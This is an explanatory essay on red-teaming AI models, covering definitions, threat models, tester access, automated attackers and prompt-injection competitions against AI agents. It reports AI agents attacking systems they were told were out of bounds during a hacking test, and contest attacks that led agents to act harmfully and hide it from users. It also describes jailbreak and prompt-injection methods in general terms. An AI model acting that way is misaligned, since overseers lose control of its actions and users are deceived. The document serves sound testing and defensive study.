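# Red-teaming AI models: what makes it effective and how specific testing standards should be

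## What red-teaming an AI model is, and what it is not

Red-teaming is the adversarial testing of an AI model or system to find ways it fails. The testers, known as the red team, act as attackers under conditions agreed in advance and try to make the system do something its makers don't want it to do, such as give out private data or help with a crime. Companies that build large language models (the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) red-team them before release, and governments have included the practice in policy. Practitioners still disagree about which kinds of testing count as red-teaming.

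### From war games to chatbots

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the "red" in red-teaming to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop simulation game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812. Blue pieces stood for Prussian forces and red pieces for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, a research institute, ran military simulations for the US government in which red stood for the Soviet Union.

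Authorised attacks on computers began in the 1960s, when time-sharing let several people use one machine at once and so made it possible for one user to read another's files. RAND carried out "penetration studies" of these early systems, as MacKenzie and Pottinger (1997), in *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*, recount. By October 1972 a panel working for the US Air Force could report that whenever "tiger teams" had tried to get round a system's security controls, they had succeeded. (Majumdar and colleagues place the tiger teams in the 1990s, some twenty years too late.)

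Roger Schell, the Air Force officer who commissioned that panel, gave a first-hand account in *Computer Security* (1979) of teams that logged in as legitimate users, with access to a small part of the information, and found serious weaknesses within hours or days every time. Honeywell corrected all the flaws a team had reported in its Multics system, but the team broke in again through a hole the corrections had opened. Schell concluded that "the absence of demonstrated compromise is absolutely not a demonstration of security", which holds for AI models too.

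The term reached a wider public after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Within a year, the hacker conference DEF CON had hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise yet, and President Biden had signed an executive order that officially defined the practice. *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) defines AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in ..." and adds that dedicated teams using adversarial methods do it "most often". Red-teaming under this definition therefore need not involve an attack at all, as the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *AI Hacking in the White House's Executive Order* pointed out. US policy has since changed, and the order that President Trump signed in 2026 relies on voluntary cooperation from AI companies, according to Alabama Public Radio's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models*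 (2026).

The 2023 definition did not end the disagreement over whether red-teaming requires an adversary. *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming* (2025), based on a December 2024 workshop held by CSET, a Georgetown University think tank, reports general agreement that red-teaming involves adversarial methods, but also that some people use the word for safety testing in which nobody imitates an attacker. The narrower sense is more useful because, without an adversary, any organised testing would count as red-teaming and satisfy a rule that requires it.

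### How an exercise runs

Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues conducted 26 interviews and observed three public events for *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*. They report that most exercises so far have followed four steps. The organisers assemble a group of testers, give them access to the system, have them try to elicit bad behaviour, and analyse the results so that they can fix the system and test later ones.

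In an invented example, a bank puts a customer-service assistant on its website. The assistant runs on a language model that the bank licenses from a supplier. It answers questions about fees and cards, looks up the logged-in customer's account, and reads documents the customer uploads. The bank has two firm rules. The assistant must not promise to refund a fee, because only staff may do that, and it must not reveal anything about another customer's account.

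The bank's testers are two security specialists and four call-centre staff, who know how customers argue about fees. The bank gives them a copy of the assistant loaded with made-up accounts. They attack the *target*, which is the exact version of the system under test, including the supplier's model, the bank's written instructions to it, the settings and the safeguards. A *safeguard* is any measure meant to stop harmful use or behaviour. This assistant's safeguards are the model's training to refuse certain requests and a filter that scans each reply for account numbers before the customer sees it. If the supplier installs a newer model, the target changes and earlier results may no longer apply.

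One tester then asks for a refund of a late fee, and the assistant declines. She rewords the request over several messages until the assistant promises her the money. She has found a *jailbreak*, an input that gets a model to comply with a request it should refuse. A colleague tries a *prompt injection*, hiding instructions in material that an AI system reads to divert it from its user's task. He uploads a letter and asks for a summary, and the assistant follows the hidden instruction instead of summarising the letter. The bank has reason to record the two separately, because the customer is the attacker in a jailbreak but may well be the victim in a real prompt injection, where the attacker is whoever wrote the letter.

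Red-teaming also needs a *judge*, a person or program that decides whether each attempt succeeded. If the assistant replies that the bank "usually" refunds fees like this one, a lawyer might call that a promise, while a program that searches for "I promise" would not flag it. The choice of judge can greatly change the measured success rate. *What Counts as Attack Success* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) compared eight automated judges on identical outputs. On the same 520 answers from one model, one judge counted 1.9% as successful attacks and another 7.7%; a researcher who read the answers against a written guideline counted 5.0%. Some of the spread was error, since the judge that flagged the most answers included refusals that merely mentioned bombs. The rest came partly from different definitions of harm, such as whether an obviously absurd "news story" is misinformation or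 parody.

When the judge confirms a success, the testers write it up as a *finding*, which documents the target's failure and the conditions under which it occurred. The refund finding would include the full conversation, the assistant's version and settings, and the number of attempts the testers needed. Without those details, the bank's engineers may be unable to reproduce the failure and will have trouble telling whether a fix has worked.

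Some practitioners think this routine starts too late. Majumdar and colleagues want a red team involved from the start of the project, to ask whether the bank needs an AI assistant at all. Singh and colleagues likewise object to exercises that let outsiders probe only finished systems. Military red teams challenged plans as well as defences, so there is precedent for this view. But reviewing plans cannot show how a particular model behaves, which can only be learned by testing it.

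### Neighbouring kinds of test

Several other activities sit close to red-teaming, and companies often run them side by side. For the bank they would look like this:

| Activity | What the bank does | What it learns |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Puts the same 500 questions about fees to every assistant on the market | How each one scores on those questions |
| Capability evaluation | Checks whether the model can work out a complicated early-repayment charge | What the model is able to do |
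| Penetration test | Hires specialists to break into the servers behind the assistant | Whether an intruder can get in |
| Audit | Compares its records and controls with the law and its own policies | Whether it has followed the rules |
| Red-teaming | Has testers try to make the assistant break the bank's rules | Ways the assistant fails under attack |

Red teams differ from benchmarks because they can adapt their attempts to the system they are testing, whereas a benchmark's questions stay the same whatever the model answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) singles out this adaptability as an advantage. It also makes results harder to compare, because no two red teams will have asked the same things.

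Red-teaming is harder to separate from capability evaluation, and CSET notes that people often use the two terms interchangeably. In principle, a capability evaluation tests what a model can do, while red-teaming tests what an attacker can get out of it despite its safeguards. In practice, testers need some of both. If nobody can get a forged bank letter out of the assistant, the safeguards may be working, or the model may simply be bad at forging letters. CSET suggests that exercises meant to test safeguards should include a version of the model without them, which would help testers tell which explanation is right.

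According to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024), red-teaming in computer security meant modelling an adversary and mapping a system's weaknesses from that adversary's point of view, while penetration testers looked directly for holes. By that older usage, a lot of AI red-teaming is closer to penetration testing. The practical difference now is that AI red-teaming can expose failures in the model's behaviour without a break-in. The tester who talked the assistant into a refund used the same chat window as every customer. The paper also cites an older warning from the security field that people who treat a red-team exercise as an audit may share less about their weaknesses.

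Automated attack tools are harder to classify. Suppose the bank buys a tool that replays a fixed list of 1,000 known attacks and prints a score. The tool sends each attack regardless of how the model responded to the earlier ones, so it is a benchmark rather than red-teaming. It may still find a real failure, and it is an easy way to check that old vulnerabilities remain fixed. Security professionals drew a similar distinction before chatbots existed. *Keep telling yourself*, a news release from Sandia, a US national laboratory, contrasts the lab's red team with private firms that run the equivalent of simple test programs. Automated testing can still count as red-teaming. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a system that qualifies. It generates and refines its attacks during the run, under a fixed limit on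 queries, and measures how far each successful attack differs from known attack families.

Ordinary use is another hard case. A customer who stumbles on a wrong answer isn't red-teaming, but a tester who plays a confused or careless customer to try to provoke the same answer is, because the tester is deliberately looking for failures. Few people seem to know how to do this well; one practitioner told Singh and colleagues, "Nobody knows how to red-team for normal users."

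### Existence proof and measurement

A red team can show that a failure is possible, or it can estimate how often the failure happens. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) calls the first kind of result an "existence proof". Red-teaming traditionally produced existence proofs, but researchers increasingly want measurements of frequency, usually an attack success rate (the share of attack goals that the judge counts as met). Much confusion about red-teaming comes from designing an exercise to produce one kind of result and reporting it as the other.

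A single transcript of the assistant promising a refund is enough to show the bank that the failure exists, even if the tester was unusually cunning, needed 300 attempts and chose the fee on a hunch. An exercise with this aim should give skilled people as much freedom as possible to drop unproductive leads, borrow each other's tricks and change tactics partway through.

The bank cannot use "one in 300" as a failure rate, because the figure reflects one tester's skill and the order in which she tried things. To measure how often the assistant gives way, the bank must first define which requests the rate covers, perhaps refund requests of the kind its customers actually send. It could draw 200 of these at random from its records, allow the same number of attempts at each, write down beforehand what counts as a promise, and check the judge's verdicts against a careful human reading. The testers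 must also keep to the plan. If one of them discovers at request 40 that a certain wording always works, she cannot start using it at request 41, because the last 160 results would then measure something different from the first 40. That rule would cripple a search for new failures, so a bank that wants both kinds of answer is better off searching first and then measuring, in a separate exercise, how often the failures it found recur.

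Red-teaming can prove that a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that none does, as CSET puts it. Yet people often hear "we will red-team this model for safety" as a promise that the model will be safe afterwards.

### Six industry exercises

The best-known criticism of that habit is a 2024 review by Feffer and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University. They used public reports to reconstruct six red-teaming exercises: Microsoft's on Bing Chat, OpenAI's on GPT-4, DeepMind's on its language model Gopher, two by Anthropic on early versions of Claude, and the public event at DEF CON.

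The six cases had little in common beyond the name "red-teaming". Some organisers ran a single round, while others used early results to decide where to look next. Some set a specific aim, such as finding risks to national security, but more asked testers to uncover "harmful" behaviour in general. The testers were hand-picked experts in some cases and crowds of paid workers or conference visitors in others, and in some the attacker was a language model. According to two of the reports, red-teaming lasted six or seven months before release, while crowd testers spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task. Most testers could use the model only through the developer's interface, though some experts got versions without safeguards. Half of the cases came with public examples of the harmful behaviour, and one with a full dataset of 38,961 attacks.

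All six exercises found problems, and none ended in a decision not to release the model, though a developer who fixes what the testers found may have good reason to go ahead. Feffer and colleagues credit all six with exposing harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. But they often could not establish whether the fixes had worked, because the developers published so little.

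They accept that red-teaming is useful and that companies may do it well in private. They object to offering it as a cure for every possible risk, which they say verges on "security theater", a display of protection that reassures more than it protects. The review covers only what companies disclosed about exercises from 2023 and earlier, so it cannot show how good the private work was. It does support their narrower objection, because a company's statement that it has red-teamed its model could mean half an hour of testing by a conference visitor or six months of expert work. When the US standards agency NIST asked for comments on red-teaming, Google replied that the term was "often used as a catch-all", and even firms with experience of the practice asked for concrete guidance.

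## Choosing the goal, the threat model and the version to test

A red-team exercise is effective if it finds the failures that would change somebody's decision, such as whether a developer releases a model, a buyer deploys it or a regulator intervenes. The bank from the earlier example would delay its assistant if it promised a customer a refund, but probably not if it wrote a rude limerick. A supplier that also sells the model to schools might take the limerick more seriously. Organisers therefore need to settle whose decision the exercise serves before they choose what to attack.

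### Judging an exercise by the decision it informs

Google DeepMind's procedure for testing safeguards fits this definition well. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), the developer first writes a safety case, a detailed argument that its safeguards reduce a particular risk to an acceptable level. The red team then picks out key assumptions behind the argument and looks for examples that disprove them. If it finds any, the developer decides whether the argument still holds or the safeguards need more work. In its safety case, the bank might assume that the filter catches every account number. If a tester gets one past the filter, that assumption is false, and the bank must decide whether its other protections are enough.

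Counting successful attacks would be simpler, but it rewards testers for attacking the model's weakest points, whether or not those weaknesses matter. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, the same model took about five hours to jailbreak on requests about biological misuse and about ten minutes on other harmful requests. Developers had put most of their effort into protecting a few categories. A team judged by its number of jailbreaks could find about thirty easy ones in the time it needed to find one for biological misuse, which might be serious enough to stop a release. Vague goals can have the same effect. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Supporting NIST's Development of Guidelines on Red-teaming for Generative AI* (2024), companies seem to set broad goals to encourage exploration,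 but these can lead testers towards risks that are easy to explore.

The case for judging red-teaming by the novelty of its findings is stronger. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal et al., 2024) describes how testers of GPT-4o's speech features found that the model sometimes replied in an imitation of the user's voice. A developer can hardly plan for a failure like that until someone finds it. But familiar flaws can matter just as much. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich et al., 2025) reports that Microsoft's red team tested a video-processing AI application and found that an outdated software component could have given an attacker access to internal resources. Security specialists had known about that type of flaw for years. Although the finding wasn't novel, it was effective by the decision test because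 Microsoft updated the component and isolated it from the network.

The decision test also rules out some questions that sound important. In *AI safety is not a model property* (AI Snake Oil), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that red-teaming should not try to establish whether someone can misuse a model, because someone always can. They think red teams should instead warn defenders early about what attackers can newly do with the best models, so that defenders can prepare.

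One objection is that the definition ties testers to failures somebody already worries about. Fazelpour, Hadfield-Menell and Belli (2024), in *Red Teaming AI*, point out that a system may look free of discrimination only because nobody told the red team to look for it, and that overly prescriptive targets discourage testers from looking beyond expected risks. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, add that a test can be worth running even when it doesn't change today's decision. For example, testing the refusals of a model too weak to do harm still shows whether the same safeguards are ready for a stronger successor. Both points are fair, and organisers can address them by reserving some of the testers' time for open-ended search and by considering later decisions the test could inform. An exercise that finds nothing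 can also be effective if it would have caught the important failures had they existed, but that is much harder to establish.

### The parts of a threat model

Once the bank knows which failures would stop the launch, it has to identify who might cause them. A threat model describes who the attacker is, what they want, and what skill, access, time and money they have. Here is one for the bank's assistant, with a change to each part and the testing it would require.

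| Part | The bank's threat model | If the bank changes it to | It should also test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | A customer who owes late fees | A customer who has misread the fee rules and means no harm | Muddled but honest questions |
| Aim | A written promise of a refund, for use in a complaint | Another customer's account details | The account look-up and the filter |
| Skill | Argues well and has read tips online, but has no technical training | A professional who studies how the safeguards respond | Attacks that testers revise after each failure |
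| Access | The chat window and document upload, through the customer's own account | No account, but can send letters to people who have one | Instructions hidden in uploaded documents |
| Time | One evening | Several months | Whether the protections survive each update |
| Money | None to speak of | Enough to run automated tools from a hundred accounts | Limits on attempts, and whether the bank spots the pattern |

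The bank should also write down the harm it fears and what would count as a successful attack. In this case, the harm is a dispute over a refund the bank never meant to give, and an attack succeeds if a reasonable customer would read the reply as a promise. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend starting from the harm and working backwards to the routes an attacker could take, because teams that start from a favourite attack are less likely to find problems that matter in real use.

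Changing the attacker's access alters the exercise most, because the attacker no longer talks to the assistant. A tester who knows how the assistant reads documents would then be much more useful than call-centre staff who are good at arguing about fees.

The word "attacker" can mislead, since some failures need no attacker. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) observes that people in the field usually picture a threat as a malicious actor trying to game or break the system, or as an unexpected query. Microsoft's red team also plays the part of ordinary users. Bullwinkel and colleagues think a harmful answer is probably worse when the user did nothing to provoke it than when the user worked to extract it.

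A threat model can also be too imaginative. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) says that AI red teams often leave their threat models unstated or invent them without evidence about real attackers. Some jailbreak research, for instance, pursues small gains in attack success rate without checking whether a web search would turn up the same material. Cybersecurity teams build profiles of attackers from records of real attacks and keep them up to date. The bank could use its fraud reports and fee complaints in the same way, although past cases will be a poor guide to anything that only a chatbot makes possible. The paper accepts speculative threat models for finding new kinds of attack, as long as they stay grounded in reality.

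### What Microsoft learned from 100 products

By October 2024 Microsoft's red team had tested over 100 products in more than 80 operations. The first of its eight lessons is to understand what a system can do and where people will use it. Small models often cannot read text in certain encodings, so attacks that rely on those encodings would waste the testers' time. The same model may be harmless as a writing assistant but dangerous when it summarises patients' records.

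The second lesson is that attackers rarely need advanced mathematics. Academic researchers have put much effort into gradient-based attacks, which use the model's internal calculations to find an input that produces the answer the attacker wants. Microsoft's team found that basic methods often worked as well or better. In one of its tests, a model that accepts both text and pictures usually refused typed requests for help with illegal activities but often complied when the request came through the image input. The team therefore advises trying simple methods first. That is still sensible for weakly protected areas, but a team that stops there will learn little about well-protected ones. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that, for certain kinds of malicious request, jailbreaking the best-protected models now takes longer and requires more sophisticated attacks.

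Three further lessons concern how to look for harms. Benchmarks cover only harms that people have already defined, so the red team also looks for new ones. In one operation it built a working prototype of an automated phone scammer by connecting a jailbroken model to ordinary speech software. The paper reports no trial on members of the public, so it is unknown how many people would fall for such calls. Automation helps the team test more widely, and Microsoft has released its tool, PyRIT, for anyone to use. But the team still relies on people to judge specialised or culturally sensitive answers. When it studied how chatbots respond to users in distress, including those who were grieving or spoke of harming themselves, it worked with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines for telling acceptable replies from risky ones.

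The sixth lesson is that harms such as bias are common but hard to measure. To test an image generator for gender stereotypes, the team wrote prompts about people such as a secretary and a boss without giving their genders, ran each prompt 50 times and labelled the pictures by hand. It repeated each prompt because a single picture of a male boss cannot show whether the generator is biased.

The outdated video component illustrates the seventh lesson, that AI products have the security problems of ordinary software as well as new ones. The last lesson is that nobody will ever finish securing these systems, so defenders should aim to make an attack take more money and effort than it is worth. How much protection that requires depends on the threat model, since a customer who attacks the system over one late fee will give up long before a gang that wants account details.

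These lessons are one company's account of its own work. The company chose which five cases to describe in detail and gives no figures for how often simple attacks beat complicated ones. Still, serious failures in those cases turned up in very different parts of the products, which is a good reason not to pick the attack method first.

### How testing tools narrow the choice

Many teams in effect pick the method first when they download a testing tool. CSET compares this to a bank that hires people to break into its vault. The bank will learn about burglars if it gives them lockpicks, or about con artists who talk their way past the staff if it gives them personnel files. A team with the wrong equipment may fail to get in and lead the bank to overestimate its security.

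CSET examined 23 tools, of which 18 could test a target directly and five only helped testers prepare. They range from ready-made tools, such as NVIDIA's Garak, which is built mainly around prompt injection, to frameworks such as UK AISI's Inspect. Ready-made tools are quick to run but mostly send a fixed set of inputs, so they may miss failures that emerge over a longer conversation, as the refund promise did. Frameworks can support many threat models, but the team must supply its own test data and write its own code. Without help, the bank's call-centre staff could not do that and would be limited to the threat models that developers had built into ready-made tools.

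More than half of the 18 tools that run tests use an AI model as the judge, and CSET found none that explicitly provide for human scoring. It also found no discussion in the tools' documentation of how reliable the AI judges were. If a bank needs its lawyers to decide whether "we usually refund this" is a promise, it would have to arrange that separately. It should also make sure that the tool keeps full conversations, since a summary score won't show which wording worked.

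### Which version to attack

The threat model also determines which version of the target the testers need. Ahmad and colleagues distinguish four: a model before any safeguards, one with some safeguards such as refusal training, the finished product with its full set of safeguards before release, and the live product. Testing the first shows what an attacker could do after defeating every protection. Testing a model with refusal training shows how well the model itself resists attack, and testing the finished product shows what an attacker can get past the filters and do with any tools the model controls. Only the live product includes everything, including the staff who suspend abusive accounts, but by then the public is already using it.

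To test a model without safeguards, developers sometimes make a "helpful-only" version, which follows instructions but has not learned to refuse. A model fresh from its initial training is awkward to use and may not show abilities that later training brings out. Bowen and colleagues want companies to test the helpful-only version alongside the finished model, because a decision about release needs both results. If the helpful-only version lacks dangerous abilities and the finished model refuses dangerous requests, the company can probably release the model in any form, including as a free download. If the finished model complies too readily but lacks dangerous abilities, release may still be acceptable, though the safeguards need work before a stronger model arrives. A model that has dangerous abilities but reliably refuses may be fit for release through a service the company controls, as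 long as nobody can steal the model itself. A model that has dangerous abilities and complies should not be released until its safeguards improve.

Bowen and colleagues tried this on four models from 2024. They had no access to unprotected versions, so they estimated dangerous knowledge from about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions that were bland enough for the models to answer. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 got 70–75% right, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 55% and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro 45%. They then put 39 openly dangerous questions to the finished models. GPT-4o complied with about half, and the other three with 10–15%. Whether these results permit release depends on the threshold a company chooses. If it regards 60% on the first test as too dangerous, GPT-4o needs stronger safeguards before any release, while o1 may be acceptable behind a controlled service. If it tolerates 80%, it could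 release all four. The second test was also small and used plain requests rather than jailbreaks, so it is more useful as an illustration of the method than as a measure of those models' safety.

A test result also describes one version of a model and may not hold for the next. UK AISI found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. Even during a single exercise, the developer may keep changing the model and then release a version the outside testers never saw.

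### How much access to give testers

Testers can also have more or less access to the version they attack. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sets out the options, partly because the EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. The table below summarizes them. A model's "weights" are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them can run a copy.

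| What testers get | What they can learn | Security risk |
|---|---|---|
| A chat interface or its programming equivalent | What a user could get out of the model, and the more obvious failures | Low, because the model's workings stay hidden |
| The version with the fewest safeguards | What the model can do when it doesn't refuse | A dishonest tester could use it, for example in a cyberattack |
| Raw outputs, such as the probability of each possible next word, and the ability to train the model further | How likely an answer is, from fewer samples, and whether training brings out hidden behaviour | Testers could work out the model's size and design, and leaked bypass methods would help attackers |
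| Full internals | Dangerous abilities that questioning alone would miss | Someone might reconstruct parts of the model, possibly even its weights |

Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks by keeping the model on their own servers, giving testers temporary accounts and having them sign confidentiality agreements. They think companies could easily provide what the third row describes. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluators who had tested a closed commercial model with full internal access. Background information, such as the written instructions a company gives its model, also helps testers tell whether the model refused to do a task or was unable to do it.

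Deep access helps testers find vulnerabilities faster, but it gives them advantages that no real attacker has. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how UK AISI attacked the company's safeguards against biological misuse. The testers could read the reasoning of the AI monitors that watched for misuse, switch off individual protections and continue without being banned. They produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, and OpenAI strengthened its safeguards in response. Towards the end of the testing, attacks that beat the whole system required sophisticated techniques, and developing them set off many alarms, so a real attacker would probably have been banned before succeeding. OpenAI can use the vulnerability reports to decide what to repair, and the likelihood of a ban to judge how urgent the repair is.

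A target that can act on its own can go beyond the limits of a test. Some AI agents did so in a routine test of their hacking skills on simulated networks, which UK AISI began in July 2026. OpenAI says UK AISI identified 19 such events, two of them involving its model GPT-5.6 Sol. The instructions had named several systems as out of bounds. Organisers of such tests need technical barriers around the target as well as rules for the testers.

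### Testing the model or the whole system

The hardest choice is whether to attack the model alone or the whole system it is part of, including the software around it, the people involved and how it is used. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) calls the safety of the model "upstream" and the safety of the whole system "downstream". Traditional safety engineers work downstream, assessing a self-driving car for particular roads, speed limits and weather, whereas people working on large language models usually study what the model might do in general.

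The case for testing whole systems is that attackers take the easiest way in, whether that is through the model or through ordinary software. Yet Sinha and colleagues cite a review in which AI and cybersecurity red-teamers each left out what the other tested. All 99 papers on AI red-teaming reported an attack on an AI component, and none of the 69 papers on cybersecurity red-teaming did.

In 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses a computer on the user's behalf. Its testers at first thought the product's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, but when they combined the flaws with an attack that hijacks the AI agent, the whole sequence worked about half the time. OpenAI, which fixed the flaws within one business day, said an attacker could have taken control of the computers the agent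 was using and impersonated the user on other websites. A test of the model alone would have missed the software flaws, and conventional penetration testers might well have dismissed them.

AI Snake Oil makes the more basic argument that the model often lacks the information it would need to behave safely. A phishing email, for example, is an ordinary email with a malicious link or attachment, and the model that writes the text may never see where the link leads. It could refuse to help with phishing only by refusing to write emails. Spam filters and lists of dangerous websites are better placed to stop the attack.

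The best argument for testing the model is that attackers sometimes get hold of it without the system. Anyone can download an open-weight model and train away its refusals, and thieves might copy a closed one. The system's filters and account bans then no longer apply, so the risk depends on what the model itself can do. A flaw in a model may also reappear in every product built on it, and if the developer finds it first, many customers won't each have to. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves accept that models should refuse to produce material such as child sexual abuse imagery, which is harmful whatever anyone does with it. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to their essay, goes further and argues that it is unhelpful to rule out either level entirely, since some protections work best in the model and others in the system around it.

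Evidence since 2024 has strengthened the case for testing models. Narayanan and Kapoor played down the risk of models giving out information about pathogens, partly because the hard steps for a would-be bioterrorist lay in the laboratory. UK AISI has since found that models are up to 90% better than human experts at helping people troubleshoot laboratory experiments, so developers have good reason to measure such abilities before they build a product. But Narayanan and Kapoor are still right that most of the questions a would-be bioterrorist would ask concern ordinary biology, and that a model cannot easily identify who is asking or why.

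Much of this dispute arises because testers have different decisions to make. A supplier considering publishing its model's weights should test the model without safeguards, because the filters won't be included with the weights. The bank should test the finished assistant, along with how its staff respond when a customer shows them a screenshot of the assistant promising a refund. Neither can easily do the other's test, since the bank is unlikely to get the unprotected model and the supplier doesn't know the bank's refund rules.

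## Experts, crowds and automated attackers

Once the bank has settled the threat model and the version to test, it still has to choose who will attack the assistant. It could hire a few specialists, invite hundreds of strangers to compete for prizes, or leave a program running overnight. Each would search differently and would probably find different failures.

| Attacker | How it searches | What it would probably find | What it would probably miss |
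|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | Start from an idea about why the assistant might fail, and change it as they learn | A refund promise that turns on a little-known fee rule, or a harm nobody had listed | Problems outside their own field, and anything they run out of time for |
| A crowd | Hundreds of people try their own ideas at once and build on what works | Many wordings that produce a promise, including some that bank staff would never think of | Failures that take special knowledge or earn no prize |
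| An automated attacker | Writes attempts, scores them and builds on the best | A rare wording that works after hundreds of failures | Failures that its scorer doesn't recognise |

Experts, crowds and automated attackers overlap in practice. Experts write scripts to test their ideas, and competition entrants can automate their attacks. The differences still matter, because more effort of the same kind won't fix a program's bad scorer or a crowd's tendency to repeat the same attacks.

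### How automated attackers search

Most automated attacks on language models repeat four steps, which *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) calls propose, score, select and update. The program writes some attempts, tries them on the target and scores the responses. It keeps the most promising attempts and uses them to write the next batch.

One of the paper's attackers uses a language model to write eight attempts at a time. A second model comments on the target's responses and scores each attempt from 1 to 10. The program then gives the first model a mix of its best attempts and some random ones, and has it generate eight more. This attacker can send the target up to 800 attempts in each scenario. Another attacker also retrains the attacking model along the way, making the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely.

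An automated attacker tends to find more of what its scorer already detects. If the bank's program received only a yes or no on whether the assistant had promised a refund, four hundred refusals would all score the same, and the search would be little better than guessing. Designers therefore use a graded score, in which a sympathetic reply might get 3 and "we usually refund this" might get 7. The program then repeats whatever raises the score, even if the replies are no closer to a promise. If the scorer is built to detect explicit commitments, it will give a low mark to "you won't need to worry about that fee". The program will then drop a line of attack that a lawyer would have wanted to see, and produce more variations on the replies that score well.

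The score can also reward attempts that achieve nothing. One of Nasr and colleagues' attackers learned to exploit language models' tendency to echo repeated text, which scored highly but showed nothing about the defence being tested. The researchers therefore checked all their successful attacks by hand.

There is some evidence that the problem of attacks exploiting a judge's quirks is manageable. *AgenticRed* (2026) describes a system in which a language model designs whole attack programs and improves on the most successful ones. Although the system selected programs using one automated judge, they also did well under a second, so they were evidently not just exploiting the first judge's quirks. On one older open-weight model, they beat an established method by 300% under the second judge. But both judges look for harmful answers to harmful requests, so they could miss other kinds of failure.

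Programs can also invent attack methods. *AutoRedTeamer* (2025) reports a success rate of 75% when its program used only attacks devised by people, 78% when it used only attacks the program had proposed, and 82% or 86% when it used both kinds (the paper gives both figures). The program's attacks were new ways of causing harms that somebody had already defined, and a program that is good at finding such attacks may still be poor at noticing a new harm.

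### Two public competitions

The best evidence about crowds comes from two competitions run by Gray Swan, a company that hosts contests in attacking AI models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the first, and *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the second. In both, participants attacked AI agents, which can take actions such as sending emails or changing files.

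| | Agent challenge | Prompt-injection competition |
|---|---|---|
| Length | A month, March to April 2025 | Three weeks |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successful attacks | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |

In the agent challenge, each scenario gave participants an agent, a set of simulated tools and a specific rule to make the agent break. In one, a medical assistant was not supposed to disclose another patient's records. The organisers hid the models' names and added new scenarios every week. They paid participants for the number of successes, for speed and for being the first to break a model. An AI judge gave a quick verdict, and participants who disagreed could appeal to experts from UK AISI and its US counterpart.

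Participants broke every model on every type of behaviour the organisers had chosen. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, attacks hidden in material the agent read succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks made directly in the chat. The totals work out to about one success in 29 attempts, a much lower rate because a session could contain many attempts. The organisers later replayed 4,700 of the successful attacks on 19 models, including two that participants had not attacked. Most models broke nearly all the rules within 10 to 100 tries.

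The second competition covered only attacks hidden in outside material, and it made success harder. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and gave no sign of it in its final answer. In one scenario, the attack had to make an agent sorting emails mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. Requiring concealment is sensible because users tend to read the answer and skip the long record of the agent's actions. A program usually checked the action, and a language model judged the answer.

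Every model failed this test too, but attackers succeeded in 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5, compared with 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. They broke Opus in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and Gemini in all 37. The attackers also had advantages that a real attacker would lack, such as seeing the user's whole conversation with the agent beforehand.

The number of participants in a competition is a poor guide to how many people found something important. Dziemian and colleagues note that a small number of skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results. The most widely effective family of attacks, which worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models, consisted of 63 nearly identical texts, all written by one person. A competition is therefore partly a way for organisers to find a few experts they didn't know about.

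To test whether attacks transferred between models, the researchers tried 2,679 successful ones on all 13 models and two others. Only 44 had originally broken Opus, the hardest model to break, but 44% to 81% of those worked on each of the other models. Attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus. Participants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for the next, which may have made attacks look more transferable than they are. Some attacks also failed when the researchers repeated them on the model they had originally broken.

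CAISI, the US standards centre, helped analyse the data. Its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* concludes that attacks developed on robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but not the other way round. It suggests that the attacks that carry over may exploit weaknesses common to how models follow instructions. CAISI also stresses that security tests have to keep changing as attackers do, and that more capable models were not always more robust, so a buyer cannot assume that the most capable model is the safest.

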